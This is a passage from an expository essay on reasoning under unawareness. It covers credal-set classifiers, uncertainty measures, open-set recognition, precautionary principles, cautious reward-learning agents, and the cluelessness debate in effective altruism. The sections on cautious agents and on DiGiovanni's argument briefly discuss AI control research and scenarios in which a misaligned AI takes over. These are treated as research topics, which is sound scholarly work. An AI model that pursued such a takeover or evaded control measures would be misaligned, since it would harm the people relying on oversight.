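The third method keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. A model's relative likelihood is the probability it gives the training data, divided by the probability the best model gives them. You choose a threshold α and keep the models whose relative likelihood is at least α. If a coin lands heads 6 times in 10, the best estimate of its bias is 0.6. With α = 0.9, you keep biases from 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes a fair coin. Lowering α to 0.8 widens the range to 0.49 to 0.70, which includes it.

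This resembles Kovach's threshold rule, but it doesn't count the evidence twice, because each model is a fixed hypothesis and the data are used only to keep or exclude it. Choosing the threshold still requires judgement.

Checking every possible neural network is impossible, so Löhr and colleagues train a limited number and stop each when its relative likelihood reaches a chosen value between α and 1. To make the networks differ, they initialize each one to assign nearly all its probability to one class, and vary the class between networks. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) derives credal sets from the same idea with less computation.

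The fourth method, conformal prediction, guarantees that the credal set has at least a chosen probability of containing the true distribution. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) applies it to examples labelled with whole distributions, such as the shares of annotators who chose each class. You set aside some of these examples and measure how far the classifier's prediction is from the true distribution in each. If you set aside 99 examples and choose a probability of 90 per cent, you take the 90th smallest distance. The credal set for a new case then contains every distribution within that distance of the prediction.

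The guarantee assumes that the new case and the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also holds only on average across cases, as *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out, so the sets can still be usually wrong for some rare kind of case. The guarantee is therefore least useful for unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones that matter for unawareness.

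### Measuring the size of the ignorance

To compare sets, researchers reduce each one to a number. A common choice starts from Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is:

S(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of class k.

With two classes, entropy is 0 if one of them is certain and 1 if they are equally likely. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy of any distribution in the set minus the lowest. If the doctor's interval for a parasite is 0.05 to 0.4, entropy is highest at 0.4 (0.97) and lowest at 0.05 (0.29), so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.68.

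González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, criticise this measure because it is just the difference between two quantities and has no clear meaning of its own. They propose half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. With two classes, this is half the width of the interval.

| Interval | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy | Entropy gap | Half the width |
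|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.175 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The second interval is wider than the first, but its entropy gap is less than a fifth as large, because entropy changes little near 0.5. This seems to be a serious flaw in a measure of ignorance.

The distance measure also did better than the entropy gap when a classifier declined to answer the cases with the highest uncertainty scores. González-García and colleagues averaged the classifier's accuracy on the remaining cases over different rates of refusal. On 59 datasets with at most ten classes, the mean was 86.8 per cent with the distance measure and 79.5 per cent with the entropy gap. Their measure of aleatoric uncertainty did better than both, at 89.2 per cent, so on familiar data, noise may predict mistakes better than ignorance does.

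### Tests on unfamiliar images

A good measure of ignorance should be higher for images unlike any in the training data. Researchers usually test this by training a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and then testing it on a mix of CIFAR-10 images and images from elsewhere. They report the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1.

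In 2024 tests of the credal wrapper, which takes the range of an ensemble's answers, this score was 0.938 for photographs of house numbers. The usual epistemic measure for the same five networks, the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, scored 0.896. On a harder test with ImageNet, a much larger collection, the credal wrapper's lead was only 0.662 to 0.657. The entropy of the average prediction, which needs no credal set, scored 0.948 on the house numbers but only 0.502 on the harder test.

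In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) compare seven credal methods, including a new one that applies relative likelihood locally. For each new image, the program looks for training images with similar features, the numbers the network computes just before it assigns probabilities. Each training image counts as evidence for its own class, with a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how similar it is to the new image. If the weights add up to 6 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", the interval for "cat" is 0.53 to 0.67 with α = 0.9, the same as for the coin. If they add up to only 0.6 and 0.4, the interval widens to 0.37 to 0.80.

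The table gives the scores for five of the methods, all using the entropy gap. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain objects fairly similar to those in CIFAR-10, while the house numbers and scenes are less similar.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of an ordinary ensemble | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| Range of networks trained for different mismatches | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.920 |
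| Relative likelihood, α = 0.95 | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.969 | 0.917 |
| Cheaper version of relative likelihood, α = 0.95 | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| Local relative likelihood, α = 0.95 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The local method performs best in every column. Training the networks for different mismatches made almost no difference here, although Wang and colleagues found consistent gains in their tests. Small differences between papers mean little, because relative likelihood with the same α scored only 0.917 on house numbers in the 2025 paper.

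As the researchers corrupted pictures of blood cells more severely, the classifier's accuracy fell considerably. The local method's sets widened much more than the older methods' sets, which widened only slightly. The same paper uses credal sets to make a simulated driver avoid hazards it has rarely observed.

However, wider sets are not always better at picking out unfamiliar images. In the 2025 paper, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 cut the score on house numbers from 0.948 to 0.582, because the sets for familiar images also became wide. Yet a lower α made the sets more likely to contain the distribution of labels that human annotators gave. So sets that often include the true distribution can still be bad at signalling unfamiliarity. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) therefore proposes a more direct test of whether sets can contain the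 true distribution.

### What a wide set leaves out

Suppose someone gives a photograph of an airplane to a classifier whose only classes are "cat" and "dog". Every distribution in its credal set assigns the two classes probabilities that add up to 1, so "neither" gets a probability of zero, even if the set contains all possible distributions over the two classes. The doctor had the same problem when her credences in a virus and a bacterium added up to 1. A wide set may be a sign that something is unfamiliar, but it doesn't identify the missing class or show how likely it is.

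Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's uncertainty about which known label fits an image is an unreliable sign that none of them does. Either kind of uncertainty can be high when the other is low. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier is uncertain about the label even though the photographs are familiar. Standard uncertainty measures scored only about 0.6 at distinguishing these photographs from unfamiliar images. Classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as about familiar images.

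Li and colleagues also deny that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty solves the problem. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate. Unlimited photographs of cats and dogs could eliminate a program's epistemic uncertainty about how to tell them apart, but the program could still be shown an airplane, which is neither. In their experiment, a Bayesian classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training data grew.

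This is a strong objection to measures based on disagreement between models. It has less force against the local method, because an image with no similar training images has little evidence behind it, however large the collection is. But that method depends on the network's features, and nothing in training makes a network learn features it doesn't need to tell its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. A detector based on distances between features scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs were similar to those for cats. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge the objection in their 2026 paper and do not claim to have resolved it.

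Estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be unreliable even for familiar classes. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimates do little better than chance when the data are noisy. Those estimates come from distributions over models rather than credal sets, but many methods of both kinds use ensembles.

### Adding an "unknown" class

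In open-set recognition, a program must classify cases from known classes and reject the rest. *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) lists three errors: accepting an unknown case as known, rejecting a known case as unknown, and giving a known case the wrong label. A program could reject any case whose credal set is too wide, but a stricter limit reduces the first error only by increasing the second. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) measures how much predictions change when the network's weights change slightly. It finds that this signal can fail when an unknown case closely resembles a known class, and adds a second stage of detection for such cases.

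Another approach is to give the classifier an "unknown" class and train it on examples of other things. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "unknown" examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown but failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In effect, the classifier had learned a class of things like cups and skyscrapers rather than a class for everything else.

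In 2016, Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult added a layer to a neural network to estimate the probability that a case belongs to no known class. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that most such work aims at accuracy and offers no statistical guarantee for small samples.

Their own method outputs a set of labels rather than a set of distributions, and the set can include a "joker" that stands for every label not yet seen. Without a joker, conformal prediction misses its coverage target when new labels are common. If half of all new cases have a label missing from the data, the sets must miss the true label at least half the time, even if the target is to include it 90 per cent of the time.

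The decision to include the joker depends on the same count as the Good–Turing estimate, the number of labels seen exactly once. Suppose a doctor has records of 199 patients, and 19 diseases appear only once. The method adds 1 to both numbers and divides, which gives 20/200 = 0.1. If she allows a 5 per cent risk of wrongly leaving the joker out, she keeps it, because 0.1 is above 0.05. She can also use the new patient's symptoms. If he looks more like the patients with common diseases than 15 of the 19 one-off cases did, only the other four count. The result is then 5/200 = 0.025, which is below 0.05, so she can drop the joker.

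Xie and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with a target of 80 per cent. Their method met the target with every sample size from 2,000 to 6,000 photographs, while the standard method fell short with small samples, where many of the people were new.

Unlike Walley's model, this method treats past surprises as a reason to expect more. But its guarantee assumes that new diseases turn up in the same way as before, so it could fail if an epidemic began. The joker also gives the doctor no probability to use in choosing a treatment. To get one, she could treat the classifier's credal set as conditional on the cause being a known one, and combine it with a separate interval for "something else". Suppose the classifier gives a virus 0.3 to 0.7, she gives "something else" 0.05 to 0.5, and any value in one interval can go with any value in the other. Her interval for a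 virus is then 0.3 × 0.5 to 0.7 × 0.95, or 0.15 to 0.665. The classifier supplies only the first interval, so she still has to justify the second from her records of past surprises.

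## Whether unawareness justifies caution toward unfamiliar options

When the doctor considered a new drug that might have an effect nobody had imagined, maximin told her to reject it. Many people share this caution about unfamiliar options. One argument for it has three steps:

1. Unfamiliar options have more unconceived consequences than familiar ones.
2. Unconceived consequences make an option's expected utility more imprecise.
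3. Imprecision in an option's expected utility counts against it.

If all three are true, someone choosing between two options that otherwise look equally good should take the familiar one.

### From unfamiliarity to imprecision

Awareness growth always takes people by surprise, yet Steele and Stefánsson observe that people seem to learn which situations are more likely to bring it. In their book, they try to reconcile these two facts. With the "subjective" catch-all they accept, a doctor can give "an effect I haven't thought of" more weight for a new drug than for an old one.

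Suppose that 1,998 patients have taken the old drug and 38 have taken the new one, all without unexpected effects. In Walley's model with s = 2, the probability that the next patient has an unexpected effect is at most 2/2,000 = 0.001 for the old drug and 2/40 = 0.05 for the new one. Suppose also that the old drug has a utility of 6 and the new one 7 if nothing unexpected happens, and that an unexpected effect would make the utility of either drug somewhere between −100 and 10. The old drug's expected utility then ranges from 5.89 to 6.00 and the new drug's from 1.65 to 7.15, so the first two steps hold in this case.

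One objection is that familiar options have unconceived consequences too. In *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, Vierø (2021) gives COVID-19, HIV and mad cow disease as examples of familiar actions leading to new consequences. This doesn't refute the first step, which is only that unfamiliar options have more unconceived consequences. But it shows that a long record is reassuring only about surprises that would have shown up in it. If the old drug causes an illness after thirty years, the doctor can't learn this from 1,998 patients followed for one year.

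The second step also has exceptions. If she gave the unexpected effect a single probability and a single utility, as Karni and Vierø's model allows, the new drug's expected utility would be a single number. If she could stop the new drug early enough to prevent any result worse than 0, its expected utility would range from 6.65 to 7.15. It would then be better than the old drug under every function in her set.

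### From imprecision to caution

The third step is the weakest. Under maximality, imprecision makes the new drug incomparable with the old one rather than worse, so the doctor may prescribe either. E-admissibility also permits both. Maximin favours the old drug, because its lowest expected value is 5.89 and the new drug's is 1.65, while maximax favours the new one. The argument therefore needs an ambiguity-averse decision rule, and the doctor can have a credal set without accepting such a rule.

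Even maximin penalises an option only for a low minimum expected utility, not for imprecision as such. If an unexpected effect of the new drug could only have a utility between 7 and 100, the drug's expected utility would range from 7 to 11.65. Maximin would prefer it to a drug worth exactly 6.9, despite its greater imprecision. To apply maximin, the doctor therefore needs some idea of how bad the unimagined effects could be. If she can set no limit, neither drug has a minimum expected utility, since the old one might also have unimagined effects. Maximin then gives her no reason to prefer the familiar drug.

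### A precautionary principle based on past surprises

In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend caution without relying on the third step. They argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the harms of poorly understood options. People can't list the hazards they have missed, but they can remember similar decisions that went wrong because of unforeseen hazards. This gives them inductive grounds to expect more of them.

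Grant and Quiggin propose two rules for cases where people have a secure plan, meaning one that is not open to surprises:

- The strong form excludes every plan that is open to unfavourable surprises.
- The modified form allows such a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the loss to a known amount, smaller than the gain to expect if no surprise occurs.

Suppose a regulator is considering a project with benefits of 10. She knows of a hazard with an expected cost of 2, so approval seems to be worth 8. She doesn't know that there is a 0.3 chance of a worse hazard instead, with an expected cost of 30. A study costing 1 would reveal which hazard the project has. Rejecting the project without a study is the secure plan.

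| Rule | What the regulator does | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, counting only known hazards | Approves without a study | −0.4 |
| Strong form | Rejects without a study | 0 |
| Modified form | Commissions a study and approves unless it reveals the worse hazard | 4.6 |

The strong form beats the first rule here, but it wouldn't if the worse hazard had a probability of 0.2, because approval without a study would then be worth 2.4. In general, Grant and Quiggin show that the strong form does better only if the first rule's true expected payoff is below that of the secure plan. They also prove that the modified form does better than the strong form if a fallback exists and the probability of an unfavourable surprise is below one half.

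The regulator can't calculate the last column because she doesn't know about the worse hazard. Grant and Quiggin accept that induction from past surprises gives her no definite probabilities. She has to judge the rules by how well they have worked in similar cases.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precautionary principles forbid everything, including inaction, because every option carries some risk. Grant and Quiggin reply that their principle applies only when a secure plan is available. This answers the charge of incoherence but narrows the principle considerably. A doctor with a feverish patient can't treat "do nothing" as secure, and for choices that affect the whole future, it may be impossible to say which option is cautious.

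The principle is more useful for deciding who has to provide evidence. Suppose a developer receives the project's benefits but doesn't pay for any damage. If the regulator approves projects by default, the developer has no reason to pay for a study that could only lead to rejection. Rejecting projects that come without a study would give the developer a reason to pay for one.

Grant and Quiggin's later paper, *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, derives this kind of behaviour from axioms about preferences. However, the philosopher Martin Peterson has proved that some precautionary principles conflict with other plausible conditions on choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends these results to cases where people lack probabilities or can't compare the outcomes.

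### Good surprises and missed discoveries

Surprises can also be good. Researchers testing sildenafil as a heart drug discovered the effect for which it is now sold as Viagra. A defender of caution can reply that good and bad surprises need not balance, and that past cases may show whether surprises are good or bad on average. Suppose the doctor's records suggest that unexpected drug effects have an average utility of −20, and she settles on a probability of 0.05 that the new drug has such an effect and 0.001 that the old one does. The new drug's expected utility is then 5.65 and the old one's is 5.97, so she should choose the old drug even if she is neutral about ambiguity. If the average were −10, the new drug would be better, at 6.15 to 5.98.

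This seems to be the best argument for caution, but it isn't an argument from imprecision. It depends on a record of past surprises, and that record may be biased. A cautious regulator sees the bad surprises from projects she approved but never the good ones from projects she rejected. DiGiovanni's worry about which hypotheses happen to occur to people also applies, since colleagues may talk more about disasters than about pleasant side effects.

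Without such a record, people may rely on their temperament. In a theoretical study of entrepreneurs, Madotto finds that people who know their awareness is limited place less value on information. This further discourages pessimists from starting a business, while it leads optimists to experiment less and continue with their projects.

Caution can also prevent people from getting the experience that would extend their awareness. In the regulator's case, the strong form rules out even the study, because a study that led to rejection would leave her 1 worse off than if she had done nothing. The same problem arises if every doctor waits for a longer record before prescribing the new drug. After 298 patients without an unexpected effect, even maximin would recommend the drug, because its lowest expected utility would be 6.29, which is above the old drug's highest, but doctors would first have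 to treat another 260 patients with it.

The natural reply is to try unfamiliar options on a small scale and keep a way out, which the modified form permits. Vierø describes a model by Joseph Halpern and colleagues that allows for this with a special "explore" action, which may reveal actions the decision maker had not known about. Small trials work less well when harm is irreversible or appears only after many years.

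### Whether surprises make people more cautious

Experiments can test whether surprises make people more cautious, but not whether that caution is justified. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, had 508 participants choose between lotteries and sure payments. In the first 16 rounds, the main groups faced the same lottery, with seven possible results, including a Twix bar and a very unlikely loss of €20. One group saw all the results and their probabilities, and a second saw only the results. A third saw four of the results and knew there might be others, which appeared later.

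Everyone then chose between sure payments and new lotteries with two possible results and known probabilities. The first group took the lottery 9.63 times out of 16 on average, the second 9.17 times and the third 8.91 times. The groups differed more in how strongly they avoided lotteries with widely spread results. The estimated effect of a lottery's standard deviation was −0.32 in the first group, −0.48 in the second and −0.59 in the third. The third group was more willing than the first to take lotteries with little spread.

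Replacing the €20 loss with a €20 gain left the ranking of the groups unchanged, so bad experiences don't seem to explain the result. When people saw all the probabilities, roughly tripling the variance of the first lottery didn't change their later choices.

The first 16 rounds are closer to the doctor's problem, because the third group had to decide whether to take a lottery with hidden results. Mengel and colleagues report that this group took the lottery less often, but their estimates imply this only when the sure payment was below about €6.40. When the sure payment was higher, the group was more likely to take the lottery, perhaps because the four results it could see from the start were all €6 or more.

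Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, found no significant effect of unawareness on later choices. Their 437 participants chose between a lottery and various sure payments, did the same with a second lottery, then returned to the first. Depending on the group, the second lottery had no hidden outcomes, hidden outcomes that people didn't suspect, a known number of hidden outcomes, an unknown number of them, or some unknown likelihoods. None of the groups that faced hidden outcomes differed significantly from the control group in how they valued the first lottery afterwards. The only significant difference involved unknown likelihoods, and it appeared only among the 138 people who chose consistently both before and after the second lottery.

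Ma and Schipper suggest that people in the earlier experiment went from a lottery with seven results to lotteries with two, and may have suspected that some results were still hidden. They were told otherwise in the instructions, but might not have fully believed this after just encountering hidden results. But Ma and Schipper tested only one lottery before and after, and their hidden results were payments of $0 and $8, which are not very surprising. They call their own test weak and their findings preliminary.

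Later work looked at beliefs instead of risk-taking. In two experiments, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022, *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*) found that people did not expect results they had neither seen nor heard about. If this is typical, people may neglect the unknown until something prompts them to think about it, which gives some support to a rule that reminds them to do so.

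### Agents designed for caution

Researchers have also tried to build caution into artificial agents. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β, such as 0.95. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward under those models is highest. It lets a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better, or when every policy's lowest expected reward is zero.

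Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. They also proved that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers never thought of that event. The proof uses a model that matches the true world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The agent cannot distinguish this model from the truth before the event. If the model is among those the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

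The probability of failure is at most 1 − β divided by the pessimistic model's starting probability. If that starting probability is 0.001, β must be at least 0.99999 to guarantee a risk of failure of no more than 1 per cent. The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones, so the agent would be just as reluctant to cause a welcome surprise. The guarantee also requires the agent's models to include the true world from the start, so the agent is not unaware of a danger in the sense that its designers may be. Cohen and Hutter acknowledged that the agent is impractical to compute except with very simple sets of models.

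A related problem arises in language models. Developers often try to keep a model's behaviour close to that of a system trained to imitate people. In 2024 Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued that this is unreliable in new situations, where the imitator's predictions of what people would do are uncertain, and proposed a more cautious imitator.

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to respond to ambiguity instead of fixing the response in advance. The agents practised on many tasks with access to an ensemble of models, whose predictions tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, so they could learn from experience how to act when the models disagreed. As the models learned from the same data, their predictions converged and ambiguity became ordinary risk. The method fits the idea that caution should depend on how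 surprises have turned out, but it fails if all the models make the same mistake about something new. The simulated driver in Löhr and colleagues (2026) gets its caution from credal sets instead.

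## When imprecision leaves far-reaching choices without a ranking

Until now the doctor has cared only about her patient. Suppose she also wants to give part of her salary to charity, and cares equally about everyone her gift might affect, including people who will live thousands of years from now. She can foresee very few of the gift's effects. Philosophers call this cluelessness, and some argue that it leaves her with no reason to think that one charity does more good than another.

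### From cluelessness to imprecision

In 2000, James Lenman raised the problem that an action's consequences continue long after anyone can trace them, and that the distant ones may matter far more than the ones we can see. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives the example of Johann Kühberger, who said he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when they were both boys.

One response is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they make no difference to expected value. Hilary Greaves pointed out in 2016 that people often have reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. Nets that protect children from malaria may increase the population, because more children survive, or reduce it, because parents have fewer children when they expect them to survive. It is even harder to say whether a larger population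 would be good.

Mogensen compares a charity that distributes nets with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children, at about $7,500 per wish. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the nets charity could do as much good as saving a young child's life for $757 to $3,197. But a gift to either charity might slightly change the chance of human extinction, and Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. So Mogensen thinks a reasonable credal set will include at least one function on which granting wishes does more good in expectation. Under maximality, someone who cares only about the overall good may then give to either charity.

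### DiGiovanni's three premises

DiGiovanni draws a more general conclusion from unawareness. The 2026 version of DiGiovanni's argument has three premises:

- **Normative:** To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of you, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in its favour is not enough.
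- **Conceptual:** If you understand the consequences only coarsely enough, you have no reason to expect either action to come out ahead, or to expect a tie.
- **Empirical:** Unawareness makes everyone's understanding of any two actions that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni's notion of unawareness includes possibilities that people can describe only roughly, as well as those they haven't thought of at all. The conclusion applies only to impartial grounds, so the doctor can still be honest and compassionate, and treat her patient, without adding up the effects on everyone who will ever live.

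### Expected value under unawareness

DiGiovanni's 2025 essay models the reasoning in four steps:

1. List the hypotheses you have thought of, and add a catch-all.
2. Imagine finer versions of each, and give each version a value. "A misaligned AI takes over", for example, might mean that an AI with harmful goals turns everything it can reach into paperclips, or that it leaves humans 1 per cent.
3. Use a set of weightings for these versions instead of just one. One weighting might give the paperclips 0.8 and the other version 0.2, and another might do the reverse.
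4. Work out each action's expected value under every weighting. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under all of them.

The last step is maximality. The finer versions are only rough stand-ins for possible futures that nobody can describe in full.

Here is an illustration with the two charities. Suppose that the direct benefits of the nets are worth 1 more than those of the wishes. The doctor gives a credence of 0.9 to the hypothesis that the nets' main indirect effect is on population, and 0.1 to the catch-all. The population effect is worth either 10 or −10, and the unimagined effect is worth either 20 or −20. She allows the good version of each a weight of either 0.8 or 0.2. If both get 0.8, the nets' expected advantage is

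1 + 0.9 × (8 − 2) + 0.1 × (16 − 4) = 7.6.

| Weight on a good population effect | Weight on a good unimagined effect | Expected advantage of the nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −3.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −5.6 |

The sign changes, so neither charity is better.

DiGiovanni's example is AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. Suppose it lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 0.02 and raises that of a future run by benevolent humans by 0.01. The remaining 0.01 goes mostly to futures with zero value. If a future run by AI is worth 0.7 and one run by benevolent humans is worth 2, the research has an expected value of about 0.006. If the human future is worth only 0.2, the expected value is about −0.012. The research could also make a takeover more likely, perhaps by making companies complacent.

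DiGiovanni admits to making up the numbers, and says nobody has grounds for more precise ones. This is a fair defence of using ranges. But the example only shows that the sign can change within these ranges, and someone could still have good reason to use narrower ones.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

William MacAskill accepts the cancelling argument for effects such as changes in who gets born. In the illustration, cancelling means giving every version a weight of 0.5, so the nets come out better by exactly 1.

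DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Suppose an advocate for the welfare of digital minds treats the effects she hasn't imagined as balanced. She then realises that public sympathy for AIs might help a misaligned AI take over. This should change what she expects from the possibilities she still hasn't imagined, but she can't tell by how much. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the remaining effects still balanced exactly.

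This reply works well against anyone who would assume an exact balance whatever they discovered. It works less well against someone with a single prior, who can start with a balance and update to a new number after each discovery. To answer this second person, DiGiovanni has to return to the claim that any such number is arbitrary.

### Best guesses and sandwiches

Gregory Lewis argues that because forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, similar thinking should give guesses about the overall good that are at least better than nothing. If the doctor's guesses are even slightly reliable, she should follow them.

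DiGiovanni grants that forecasting records are weak evidence for such guesses, but points out that nobody has checked guesses about total consequences. The doctor would also have to weigh this evidence against explicit models of the consequences and against the biases that affect which hypotheses occur to her. If she relies on another hunch to do the weighing, the same question arises about that hunch. A record of forecasting elections therefore doesn't settle the matter, though it may still have some value, and a person with a single prior would let it decide the choice.

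Lewis and Carl Shulman also argue that people make better decisions with precise numbers. DiGiovanni answers that "better" must mean better on average over some collection of decisions. To apply that average to a new decision, one must already have a precise view of how closely it resembles the old ones.

Richard Ngo objects that people aren't clueless in everyday life, even though they are unaware of many things there too. If unawareness ruled out comparisons, people might seem to have no justification even for eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni replies that people know enough about everyday matters that such comparisons don't depend on arbitrary details.

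On this answer, eating the sandwich is still a good way to get lunch. But it may also affect who gets born centuries from now, and DiGiovanni accepts that, from an impartial point of view, people are probably clueless about how any two actions compare. So the argument does imply that eating the sandwich is not impartially better than skipping it. That is less absurd than it sounds, because few people eat lunch for impartial reasons.

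### Is an idealised self the right standard?

In June 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, invited essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) lists the ones it published that August. Some entrants attacked the normative premise. One argued that a weak chess player can have a good reason to protect her king without knowing what a grandmaster would do. That is true, but only because protecting the king tends to help players win, which they can check, whereas nobody can check whether a rule of thumb tends to improve the whole future.

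Another entrant argued that impartiality doesn't require considering every possible consequence, since a judge can be impartial by being competent, careful and unbiased. That is a normal use of the word, but the doctor wants to help everyone her gift affects, so its distant effects matter to her even if she can be impartial without considering them.

A different objection, which DiGiovanni credits to Hare (2010) and to Tarsney and colleagues (2025), is that incomparability conflicts with deferring to your better-informed self. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes holds a donation to the nets charity and which holds one to the wishes charity. Someone then adds something to the left envelope that is worth 0.1 under every function in the doctor's set. Before she opens the envelopes, the left one is better by 0.1 under every function. But she knows that once she looks inside, she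 will find neither better, because 0.1 is too little to settle the comparison. If she should defer to her better-informed self, she should have no preference now.

DiGiovanni replies that deference principles don't identify which option has better expected consequences, or explain why. But *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that the normative premise is itself about the verdict of a better-informed evaluator, so it is awkward for DiGiovanni to dismiss other deference principles as irrelevant. A better defence is the one available for Reflection in White's coin case. On each function taken separately, the left envelope has an expected advantage of 0.1, both before and after she takes account of what she will learn. The conflict arises only when she requires all the functions to agree.

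### Ignoring what you can't weigh

Some entrants made a pragmatic case for ignoring unawareness. If DiGiovanni is right, no choice is impartially better than any other, so the doctor seems to lose nothing by assuming he is wrong. One entrant compared her to a gambler who has seen 99 of the 100 balls in a box, all red, and must bet on whether the last is red or blue. The last ball has a 0.5 chance of being red if her prior treated every combination of colours as equally likely, but it is almost certainly red if her prior favoured simple patterns. She may as well bet on red, because the two bets are equally good under the first prior and red is better under the second.

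In the doctor's case, by contrast, some functions in her set make the wishes better than the nets rather than equally good, so according to those functions she does lose something if she chooses the nets. DiGiovanni also asks what ignoring unawareness would involve. It could mean concentrating on near-term benefits or weighing every remote effect one can think of, and these lead to very different priorities.

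The entrant suggested a prior on which most actions differ only slightly in total value, so speculative arguments about vast effects would hardly change it. Statisticians similarly use smooth curves to avoid fitting noise, but they can test their curves on new data. The entrant acknowledged that nobody can run such a test for the far future, and defended the prior by saying that it makes decisions possible. That may be a reason to act on the prior, but it isn't evidence that the nets do more good.

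Other critics accept that expected values are imprecise but deny that this rules out a best guess. On one view, the doctor can compare the reasons she has found. She knows that nets save children, and she has found no equally strong reason against them. Similarly, she is confident that the sun will rise tomorrow, although she can't list everything that might prevent it. This reasoning seems right when there is no sign of strong opposing reasons. But the nets' effects on population already give some sign of such reasons, and past discoveries have reversed people's views about which projects do good.

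An essay that shared second prize defends a form of "bracketing", which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about. Under this form, one compares the options for each person and ignores the people for whom it is unclear which is better. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that DiGiovanni liked the approach but doubted that it would settle many choices, because a gift of nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others. None of the 76 entries significantly changed the minds of the judges, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Mogensen. This is weak evidence for the argument, since all three had already worked on the problem.

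### Unawareness, width and maximality

The next table uses the illustration to help separate the three sources of the result. It shows results for different ranges of weights on the good versions, and compares the full calculation with one in which the unimagined effects cancel exactly.

| Weight on the good versions | Unimagined effects cancel | Unimagined effects included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 | −4.4 to 6.4 | −5.6 to 7.6 |
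| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.1 to 1.9 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.28 to 1.72 | 0.12 to 1.88 |

Effects that nobody has imagined change the verdict only in the middle row. In the top row, doubts about population are enough to prevent a ranking. Mogensen's argument works in the same way. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* criticises it for leaving out important undiscovered considerations, but the omission also shows that one can reach a similar conclusion without them. Unawareness matters mostly as a reason for choosing a wide range.

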